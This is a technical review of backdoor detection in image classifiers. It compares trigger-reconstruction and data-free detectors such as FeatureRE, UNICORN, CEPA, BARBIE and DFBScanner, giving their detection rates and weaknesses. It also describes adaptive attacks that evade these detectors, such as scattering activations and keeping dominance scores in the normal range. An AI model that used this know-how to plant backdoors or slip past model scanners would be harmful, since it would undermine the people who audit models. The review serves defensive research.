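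*TED-LaST* (2025) reports that TED is less robust than these results suggest, because attacks that deliberately distort an image's neighbourhoods can weaken it. TED is vulnerable partly because it gives every layer equal weight and uses one threshold for all classes, although classes differ in how their images move through the network. TED-LaST builds a separate detector for each class and gives the layers different weights. *TED++* (2025) is designed for defenders who have few clean images, possibly only two per class.

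## Reconstructing triggers in feature space instead of pixels

FLARE and TED need triggered images, either in the training set or among the model's inputs. A defender who has only the finished model and a few clean images can instead try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse does this by searching for one small patch of pixels, which works poorly against warps and generated patterns. Later methods let the pixel changes vary from image to image, but rely on triggered images resembling each other in feature space, the space of activations at an inner layer.

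### Why one patch is not enough

A single patch cannot represent WaNet's warp, which depends on the neighbouring pixels, or the input-aware attack's patterns, which depend on the whole image. But the network may still respond to all triggered images in the same way.

In the toy version of the input-aware attack, for example, a neuron that compares the corner pixel with the average brightness has the same activation for every triggered picture. A search could find this backdoor by letting the pixel changes differ between pictures and looking for neurons whose activation stays the same.

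A search that is allowed to alter each picture differently can also fool a clean model, because it can find ordinary adversarial perturbations. The condition on the activations therefore has to rule these out, and the methods differ mainly in how they try to do so.

### FeatureRE: some neurons fixed, the rest free

FeatureRE (Wang et al., 2022) splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer. The method assumes that once the network detects a trigger, it outputs the target class whatever else the picture shows. Some neurons should then have nearly the same activations for all triggered pictures, while the others still vary with the content.

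Suppose the layer has only three neurons, and the trigger sets the third to 5 and leaves the other two free. All triggered pictures then lie on one flat plane in feature space. Wang and colleagues call such a set a hyperplane, even when the trigger fixes several neurons:

H = {a : m·a = m·t}

Here a is the list of activations, the mask m marks the neurons that the trigger controls, and t holds their values.

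To find the mask, the method trains a network F that takes a picture and returns an altered version. It adjusts F and m in turn to minimise

loss(target class, B((1 − m)·a + m·t))

B is the part of the classifier after the split, a comes from a clean picture, and t is the average of the marked activations over the altered pictures. The search thus overwrites a few activations of an ordinary picture and checks whether the classifier outputs the target class. This is Neural Cleanse's mask-and-pattern formula applied to activations, with three limits:

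1. The altered pictures must stay close to the originals, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after normalisation. Otherwise F could simply paint a member of the target class.
2. The marked activations must be nearly the same for all altered pictures, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25. This replaces the demand for one pixel pattern, and it should exclude perturbations that reach the target class by a different internal route for each picture.
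3. The mask may cover at most 5 percent of the features. If it could cover all of them, the search could overwrite everything with the features of an ordinary picture from the target class, which would work on any model.

The limit on pixel changes is loose. On CIFAR-10 it allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255, while ISSBA's trigger typically changes ImageNet pixels by about 11 levels.

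FeatureRE tries the possible pairs of source and target class, with up to 400 rounds of optimisation for each. It flags the model if overwriting the marked activations makes it classify more than 80 percent of the clean pictures as the target class. Because this threshold is fixed, FeatureRE doesn't need one class to stand out from the others, whereas Neural Cleanse does. In a test with an all-to-all patch attack, where every class is a target, FeatureRE caught 9 of 10 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones.

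The 80 percent figure is for pictures whose activations the method overwrote directly. F's altered pictures could fool the complete classifier less often, and the figure does not measure that. Wang and colleagues also use another published method to separate backdoors from universal adversarial patterns, which are single perturbations that fool a model on many pictures even if nobody has tampered with the model.

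### Detection rates beside Neural Cleanse

The table shows how many of 20 backdoored models each method detected. Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with four other reconstruction tools but not with Neural Cleanse, so the Neural Cleanse results come from *UNICORN*, a 2023 paper by four of the same researchers. The two comparisons probably used the same models, because K-ARM, the improved relative of Neural Cleanse, has identical counts in both papers for patches, filters and warps.

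| Trigger | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Neural Cleanse | K-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern in pixel space | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Image filter | 18 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| WaNet | 18 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| Input-aware | 19 | not tested | not tested | 2 |

FeatureRE, UNICORN and Neural Cleanse each wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models in these tests, and K-ARM flagged none. FeatureRE classified 92.5 percent of the WaNet and clean models correctly, compared with 67.5 percent for Neural Cleanse. For fixed-pattern triggers, the figures were 97.5 and 95 percent, so the feature-space search mainly helps against triggers that a patch cannot represent. Neural Cleanse still detected 8 of the 20 WaNet models, so some of them had a small shortcut in pixel space.

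Neither paper tested Neural Cleanse on the input-aware attack. Nguyen and Tran found that Neural Cleanse classified their models as clean, and K-ARM's result of 2 out of 20 is the closest available comparison.

With only 20 models per attack, 18 successes are consistent with a true detection rate of about 68 to 99 percent. The small differences between FeatureRE and UNICORN could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap between 18 and 8 is unlikely to be. The evidence for ISSBA is weaker because Wang and colleagues tested only five backdoored and five clean ImageNet models. FeatureRE detected four of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones.

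The limits also affect the error rates. When Wang and colleagues set the limit on pixel changes to 0.05, FeatureRE detected 18 of the 20 input-aware models and raised no false alarms. At 0.15 it raised one false alarm, and at 0.35 it detected all 20 models but raised three. Loosening the limit lets the search find more backdoors, but also more shortcuts in clean models.

An attacker who controls training can try to break the main assumption. Wang and colleagues added a loss term that makes the network's response to the trigger depend on the rest of the picture. FeatureRE's accuracy on a patch backdoor fell from 98 to 65 percent. The added term also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3 to 87.4 percent and the ASR from almost 100 to 93.7 percent. Wang and colleagues expected these drops, because a network that mixes backdoor features with ordinary ones should do both tasks worse. But a victim who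 doesn't know what accuracy to expect might accept 87.4 percent.

### UNICORN: searching for the trigger's space

FeatureRE places no particular form on the change in pixels. UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but looks for a different way of describing the picture, in which the trigger becomes a simple patch. It defines a triggered picture as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ translates the picture into another description, and φ⁻¹ translates it back. If φ does nothing, this is Neural Cleanse's formula.

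For example, let φ store a picture as its average brightness plus each pixel's difference from that average. A trigger that sets the average to 160 replaces one number in this description. In pixel space, the same trigger adds 40 to every pixel of a picture with an average of 120, and 10 to every pixel of one with an average of 150. A patch search there would have to find a large change that varies from picture to picture, but under φ the trigger is small and fixed.

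The defender doesn't know the right φ, so UNICORN trains one neural network to act as φ and another to act as its inverse, while also searching for the mask and pattern. It imposes four limits:

- Translating a picture there and back must nearly restore it.
- The mask may cover at most 10 percent of the new description.
- The triggered picture must look similar to the original, with a score above 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images.
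- A small set of activations must be enough to produce the target class when the remaining activations come from other pictures.

Two flexible networks can represent a wide range of image changes, so the formula alone excludes little. In a test with eight attacks on one type of network, the reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 94.3 percent of unseen pictures with the limit on activations and 64.6 percent without it. UNICORN thus relies on much the same internal property as FeatureRE, although its formula describes the trigger in a transformed input space.

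On a ResNet-18 model backdoored with WaNet, UNICORN's reconstructed trigger worked on 99.95 percent of unseen pictures, compared with 61.9 percent for Neural Cleanse's. The eight attacks tested include WaNet but not the input-aware attack or ISSBA. A trigger that works only on the picture it was made for would be a harder test of whether UNICORN can find a suitable φ.

### CEPA: a common shift in activation space

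*Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and makes no assumption about how the attacker adds the trigger. Its method, CEPA, gives every clean image its own perturbation and requires only that all the perturbations shift the activations at a chosen layer in roughly the same way.

For each candidate target class, CEPA minimises the average over the clean pictures of

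−log p(target class | x + δₓ) + λ·‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

Here δₓ is the perturbation for picture x, f gives the activations, and μ is the common shift. The first term pushes the picture towards the target class. The second penalises perturbations whose effect on the activations differs from the common shift. CEPA alternates between improving the perturbations and setting μ to their average effect. The perturbations start at zero, and the aim is to keep them small while the network assigns at least 90 percent of the pictures to the candidate class.

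In a clean class, the perturbations should act like ordinary adversarial ones and shift the activations in different ways. CEPA measures this with the ratio σ/‖μ‖, where μ is the average shift and σ is the typical distance of the individual shifts from it. Suppose two pictures have shifts of (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their average is (5, 0), σ is 1 and the ratio is 0.2. Shifts of (1, 5) and (1, −5) are just as long, but their average is (1, 0), σ is 5 and the ratio is 5. A backdoor should give an unusually low ratio and an unusually long average shift.

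Li and colleagues compared each model's classes using Neural Cleanse's MAD-based index, where values above 2 indicate a backdoor. They tested one CIFAR-10 model for each of four attacks and one clean model. The chessboard trigger adds a very faint pattern to the whole image.

| Layer and measure | Patch | WaNet | Chessboard | Blended | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, length of common shift | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
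| 5, ratio | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| 13, length of common shift | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| 13, ratio | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

Layer 5 separates all four backdoored models from the clean one. At layer 13, the chessboard trigger goes undetected and the ratio slightly exceeds the threshold on the clean model. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers with both measures and raising an alarm if any value reaches 2, but that rule would flag their only clean CIFAR-10 model as backdoored.

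A layer too close to the output is a problem because the signal for the target class dominates there, as Li and colleagues note for a second network. Even ordinary adversarial perturbations produce partly similar shifts there, because they all have to move images towards the same class. That may also explain the borderline result on the clean model. FeatureRE, by contrast, worked best at the last convolutional layer, where it classified 95 percent of the input-aware and clean models correctly, compared with 85 percent at the ninth layer. The best layer therefore depends on the method as well as the attack.

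The WaNet result comes from a poison-only version in which 8,100 training images, or 16 percent, carried the warp. Li and colleagues did not test ISSBA, the input-aware attack, or Nguyen and Tran's version of WaNet with noise mode. In principle, CEPA suits ISSBA and the input-aware attack because it allows a different perturbation for every image, but a test would have to show that their triggers produce one common shift.

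Li and colleagues also tested CEPA against an attack that scatters the shifts, with a patch trigger and half of the training data poisoned. CEPA still detected it, with an index of 46.36 for the length of the common shift. But the attack scattered the shifts in the layer before the output, while CEPA examined layer 5. An attack that scattered them in layer 5, or in several layers at once, would be a harder test.

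Li and colleagues criticise UNICORN for needing extra networks, which could require a lot of computation when there are many classes. They also say the defender needs suitable networks before reconstruction starts, but the UNICORN paper describes training them during the search. CEPA avoids the extra networks, but it took about two hours to check a CIFAR-10 classifier that takes 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours to check a model with 100 classes. A later version, *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025), reports that the approach compares well with a range of published defences.

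### What a successful reconstruction proves

After a successful reconstruction, a defender might conclude that the model has a backdoor, that the search found the attacker's target class, and that the reconstructed trigger is the one the attacker used. The evidence for each conclusion is different.

A change that sends pictures to one class does not by itself prove that somebody inserted a backdoor. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) points out that reconstruction methods typically cannot guarantee that what they found is more than an adversarial perturbation. Showing that there is a backdoor requires running the same search on clean models, where it should usually fail. FeatureRE includes this comparison, but 1 false alarm among 20 clean models could still be too many if backdoored models are rare.

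Even when the model does have a backdoor, the search may identify the wrong target class, and a defender needs the right one to know which predictions to distrust. FeatureRE's detection rates count a backdoored model as caught if the method flags it, so they do not show how often it also identified the right target. The CEPA tests do show this for a few models, and the true target class was the clear outlier at layer 5 for all four attacks on CIFAR-10.

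Recovering the attacker's actual trigger is even harder. UNICORN reconstructed a patch with the right colour in the right corner, but its reconstructions of other triggers did not always match the originals. CEPA's perturbation for a patch was in the right place but looked different, and it also changed other pixels slightly. In the input-aware attack, the real trigger is a generator that makes a pattern for each picture, and a pattern made for one picture fails on others. A reconstruction can activate the backdoor without reproducing the generator or this failure on other pictures.

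According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a research programme of the American intelligence agency IARPA, backdoored models often behave much the same on inputs close to triggered ones. The programme's researchers see this as a reason why gradient-based searches can find backdoors. A search that only has to get close to the trigger is more likely to succeed, but it is also more likely to stop at a trigger that differs from the original.

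There is better evidence that FeatureRE finds the attacker's mechanism than that it recovers the trigger itself. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations marked by the mask and then tested the attacker's real trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 98.2 to 0.04 percent for WaNet and from 92.4 to 0.4 percent for the input-aware attack, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The marked neurons were therefore important to the original backdoor. This is stronger evidence than a high success rate for the reconstructed trigger, because the test used the trigger that the attacker had trained into the model.

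### Many inputs for one backdoor

A result from March 2026 suggests that even this test leaves something open. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that inputs quite unlike the attacker's triggers can send a backdoored model to the target class, and that many still do so after a repair has disabled the original. They tested patches, blended patterns, WaNet and the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, with two repair methods that train the model further:

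| Attack | After BAN: original / alternatives (%) | After NAD: original / alternatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 / 80.9 | 8.9 / 63.4 |
| Blended | 9.4 / 87.5 | 7.9 / 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 / 82.0 | 10.4 / 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 / 74.2 | 10.4 / 85.0 |

With ten classes, chance alone would give a rate of about 10 percent, so the original triggers had mostly stopped working. The alternative triggers still worked 63 to 87 percent of the time. The paper's introduction gives their success rate after repair as above 90 percent, which is higher than any result for these two repairs.

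To explain this, Abad and colleagues propose that backdoor training creates a region in feature space that many different pixel changes can reach. In one experiment on a model with a patch backdoor, they moved the activations of 100 clean pictures in the direction of the average shift that the trigger causes. The mean probability of the target class rose from about 7 percent to about 90 percent at 60 percent of the full distance, and to nearly 100 percent at the full distance. The shift alone was enough to produce the target class, which supports the assumption behind feature-space reconstruction, at least for a patch.

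The evidence that all the alternatives use the backdoor is weaker. Abad and colleagues define the region as all activations that the model assigns to the target class, including those of ordinary pictures from that class. They checked that the original triggers fail on clean models but report no such check for the alternatives. Each alternative is tailored to one picture, and such adversarial perturbations often fool clean models too. On one set of CIFAR-10 models before any repair, WaNet's own trigger worked 60.3 percent of the time and the alternatives worked 100 percent of the time, so some of the alternatives probably exploited ordinary weaknesses. Testing equally large perturbations on clean models would show how much the backdoor adds.

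This uncertainty matters less to whether a reconstruction recovers the attacker's trigger. The alternatives reach the target class without matching the original, whether they use the backdoor or an ordinary weakness. A high success rate therefore cannot show that a reconstruction is the attacker's trigger. Showing that would require other evidence, such as a poisoned training image or a triggered input from a real attack.

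As Abad and colleagues note, a defender can detect a backdoor through any input that activates it, without finding the original trigger. But if the original trigger stops working after a repair, that doesn't prove the backdoor is gone. Wang and colleagues used the attackers' own triggers to measure FeatureRE's near-zero attack success rates after sign reversal, so those rates don't prove it either. Repeating the trigger search on the repaired models, with clean models for comparison, would show whether another route to the target class remains.

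## Inverting latent representations without any data: BARBIE

BARBIE, a detector from the 2025 NDSS conference, needs no images, whereas FeatureRE, UNICORN and CEPA all start their search from clean ones. It uses optimisation, as reconstruction methods do, but searches directly for activations at an inner layer. It then assesses the model by how strongly those activations control the output.

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls all of the training. The defender has the finished model but no images, clean or triggered. The defender also needs other models that are known to be clean, normally with the same architecture and training data. The main experiments used about 60 of these per dataset, and training them required data.

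### How the method works

BARBIE splits the network at a middle layer, such as the tenth layer of VGG-16. Call the part after the split T. It takes a latent vector v from that layer and returns a score called a logit for each class. The method has five steps:

1. For each class k, search for an "ordinary" vector, which makes T predict k as confidently as possible.
2. For each class, search for an "isolated" vector, which must also make every other class as unlikely as possible.
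3. For each ordered pair of classes, mix an isolated vector with an ordinary one and measure which has more influence on the prediction.
4. Summarise these measurements in a set of indicators.
5. Compare the indicators with those of the known clean models.

The ordinary vector minimises loss(k, T(v)). The isolated vector minimises

loss(k, T(v)) − α · (average of loss(j, T(v)) over all other classes j)

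A backdoored model can predict its target class because of ordinary features or the trigger's feature, and the ordinary vector may contain both. Zhang and colleagues expect the additional term to increase the trigger's share. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 increased the average detection rate from 63.8 to 98.8 percent on MNIST and from 41.3 to 96.8 percent on CIFAR-10, but made little difference on the other two main datasets. For vision transformers they set α to 0, which removes the difference between the two searches.

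The relative competition score (RCS) for classes b and k is the smallest β for which T predicts k when its input is

(1 − β) · isolated vector of b + β · ordinary vector of k

A high score means that the mix must consist mostly of k's vector before the prediction changes, so b's vector dominates.

The logits in the following example are invented. Suppose T is a single linear layer with two classes, so that mixing two vectors mixes their logits in the same proportions. The isolated "dog" vector has a dog logit of 6 and a cat logit of 0. The ordinary "cat" vector has a cat logit of 4 and a dog logit of 0. The mix then has

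cat logit: 4β

dog logit: 6(1 − β)

The cat logit is larger than the dog logit once β exceeds 0.6, so the score from dog to cat is 0.6. If "dog" is the target class of a backdoor and the trigger's feature raises the isolated vector's dog logit to 16, the score rises to 16/20 = 0.8. If the isolated vector instead contains a feature that has little effect without its matching image, the dog logit might be only 1, and the score falls to 1/5 = 0.2.

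BARBIE's indicators include every score, the averages for each class in both directions and the differences between those averages. Others describe the distribution of all the scores, such as the mean, range, standard deviation and skewness. For each indicator, the defender takes the lowest and highest values among the clean models and widens that range, with more widening for indicators that vary a lot. A model apparently counts as backdoored if any indicator falls outside its widened range.

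Without the wider range, BARBIE wrongly flagged 16 to 22 percent of clean models. But the formula in the paper would narrow the range, because it multiplies a positive upper limit by a weight and divides a positive lower limit by it, and the weights are at most 1 on the four main datasets. The formula probably leaves out an added 1, so anybody who reimplements the method should check the published code.

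### Is dominance harder to hide than distance?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor's dominance over the output is harder to suppress than the distance between triggered and clean images in latent space. An attacker can reduce that distance and keep a working backdoor, but supposedly can't remove the dominance, because a backdoor exists to control the output.

A preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this only in part. Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores from real images, using triggered images for the target class. They trained one network for each attack:

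| Model | Average score of the target class |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.52 |
| Fixed patch | 0.65 |
| Input-aware attack | 0.17 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.35 |

(Adaptive-Patch is Qi and colleagues' Ada-Patch.) The fixed patch dominates more than usual, as the argument implies, but the other two attacks dominate less. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues attribute the low values to concealment, meaning that a trigger made for one image loses its effect when another image's features are mixed in. That is plausible for the input-aware attack. The low values also mean that BARBIE detects deviations in either direction, so an attacker could try to keep the target class's score near 0.5.

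A backdoor works whenever the target class gets the highest score on triggered images, whatever that score is. If a triggered image produced exactly the same latent vector as a clean target image, the distance between the vectors would be zero, and T would give the same output for both, so their dominance would also be the same. Measuring dominance can therefore help only when the attacker has left some difference between the vectors.

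Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks meant to evade BARBIE. One adds a loss term that moves the latent vectors of triggered images closer to those of clean target images. The other scatters the vectors of triggered images so that the search is less likely to find them. BARBIE detected at least 99.7 percent of the models in every test. But neither attack is designed to keep the competition scores in the normal range, which would be the direct way to evade the method.

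The near-perfect result for the first attack is also surprising, because a complete match would leave nothing unusual for T to reveal. The match may have been poor, but the results don't show how close the vectors became. BARBIE might also be detecting the unusual training procedure rather than the backdoor. One way to test this is to train clean models with similar extra loss terms and check whether BARBIE flags them.

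The results for Qi and colleagues' attacks are more convincing, because other researchers designed those attacks and they were already known to evade detectors. BARBIE detected at least 99.6 percent of the models backdoored with Adaptive-Patch or Adaptive-Blend on each of the four main datasets.

### Results for fixed and sample-specific triggers

The evaluation covered more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack. The four main datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained 200 clean models and 200 backdoored models per attack. The table shows the percentage of models that BARBIE flagged.

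| Models | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed patch, one source class | 94.8 | 92.8 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Blended pattern | 100 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 97.7 |
| Input-aware, one target class | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean | 2.29 | 3.65 | 3.57 | 0.29 |

The input-aware attack is the only sample-specific attack in these tests, and BARBIE detected it as reliably as a fixed patch. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, BARBIE detected 90 to 100 percent of the input-aware models and 90 to 92 percent of the patch models, with false positive rates of 5.3 and 5.5 percent.

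There is much less evidence on imperceptible triggers. The input-aware patterns are visible, and the evaluation does not include WaNet or ISSBA. The closest case is the blended pattern, which is fixed and can be faint. BARBIE missed up to 6 percent of the models backdoored with this pattern. When the blended trigger worked on only one source class, BARBIE missed 16 percent of the models on CIFAR-10.

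Zhang and colleagues compared BARBIE with seven other detectors. On the input-aware attack, BARBIE's average detection rate was 43 percentage points higher than that of FreeEagle, an earlier detector that also searches for latent vectors without data. When the attack had one target class, FreeEagle detected 98.5 percent of the backdoored models trained on the traffic signs, but only 18.0 percent of those trained on MNIST.

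Some of the other comparisons are doubtful. Neural Cleanse caught at most 21 percent of the models with a fixed patch on any of the four datasets, although it had caught nearly all the models with fixed-pattern triggers in the UNICORN paper. Beatrix was designed to check images rather than models, so Zhang and colleagues adapted it by treating an unusually high or low alarm threshold as the sign of a backdoored model. On the other hand, they used some backdoored models to set thresholds for most of the competing methods, but only clean models to set BARBIE's ranges.

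Zhang and colleagues may have chosen BARBIE's other settings using information that a defender would lack. The weight that controls the widening differs between datasets, and they explain their choices by the effect on both detection rates and false alarms, but a defender without backdoored models can measure only the false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues also loosened the decision rule and tried clean reference models trained on a different dataset. When that dataset was pictures of clothing, BARBIE caught at least 99.7 percent of the input-aware CIFAR-10 models but only 50.0 percent of those with a blended trigger that worked on all classes. It wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of clean models. Backdoors in the reference models did less harm. When 10 percent of the reference models had them, BARBIE still caught at least 98.7 percent of the input-aware models.

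### Failures and results from other researchers

*Checkerboard*, the 2026 paper whose clean-label attack evaded Beatrix, also reports that BARBIE failed against a faint, fixed trigger. The test ran BARBIE's official code on 200 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Over five runs, BARBIE detected 2 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7.3 percent of the clean ones, so its alarms were no evidence of a backdoor. The target class's score averaged about 0.51, which is within the range of clean models and is the middle value at which an attack escapes notice. The attack reached this value without targeting the score.

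Correct labels alone don't explain the failure, because BARBIE had detected 96.8 percent of CIFAR-10 models backdoored with Narcissus, another clean-label attack. The network may have contributed, because BARBIE's settings depend on it. *Checkerboard* uses ResNet-18 by default, whereas Zhang and colleagues used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Running BARBIE on the same networks with an ordinary patch trigger would show whether the attack or the settings caused the failure.

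Neural Cleanse missed this attack too, with anomaly indices of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. DeBackdoor, a 2025 detector that searches for triggers using only the model's outputs, also missed it. Its reconstructed triggers worked on at most 7 percent of images, below its usual threshold of 90 percent.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 5,000 backdoored models, with 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. It groups BARBIE with existing detectors that need no data, and that group detected less than 64.1 percent of the models. The figure is for the whole group, so it doesn't show BARBIE's own detection rate.

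Yu and colleagues also criticise BARBIE's speed, reporting that it takes over five hours for a model with 200 classes. The number of class pairs rises from 90 for 10 classes to 39,800 for 200. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, calculating the scores took 1.5 seconds for CIFAR-10's 10 classes and 93 seconds for 43 classes of traffic signs.

Their own detector, DFBScanner, looks only at the weights and constants of the last layer. Suppose a trigger shifts the latent representation by δ. The shift raises the target class c's score relative to another class j by

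(w_c − w_j)·δ

where w_c and w_j are the two classes' weights. If δ is large, training tends to enlarge the target's weights in that direction. If it is small, training may adjust a few weights or raise the target's constant instead. In an example with ISSBA, the target class did not have unusually large weights, but more of its weights than usual were very low. This suggests that an imperceptible, sample-specific trigger can leave a trace in the weights as well as in the activations.

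DFBScanner detected 97.2 percent of the backdoored models, with a false positive rate of 0.95 percent, and took about a millisecond per model. Yu and colleagues chose its indicators by testing how well candidates revealed backdoors in different settings, so the scanner may do worse on attacks unlike those in the benchmark.

A contest with hidden test models produced much lower figures. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report by one of the teams, describes a task in which entrants had a minute per model to tell backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. The models covered several datasets and attacks. The winning team reached 79 percent accuracy, and the tenth-placed team reached 65 percent. These results show how difficult the task can be when competitors can't adjust a detector to the test models, though they don't measure BARBIE itself.

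A related approach, searching for triggers, also had mixed results in the larger IARPA programme. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, these searches performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds, but they needed a lot of computation and careful tuning. The searches were also harder when several triggers led to the same class or when a trigger resembled ordinary patterns in the data.

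### A verdict on the model, not on its inputs

BARBIE detects only whether a model has a backdoor. Unlike Beatrix and TED, it can't pick out poisoned training images or check an incoming image. Its latent vectors don't reveal the trigger, because the search never turns them back into images and there may be no image that would produce them. Some indicators relate to a single class and might identify the target class, but the published detection rates measure only whether BARBIE flagged the model.

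When backdoored models are rare, most of BARBIE's alarms can be false, as most of TED's can be when triggers are rare. If 10 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 models had backdoors and BARBIE caught them all, about 36 of its 46 alarms would be false.
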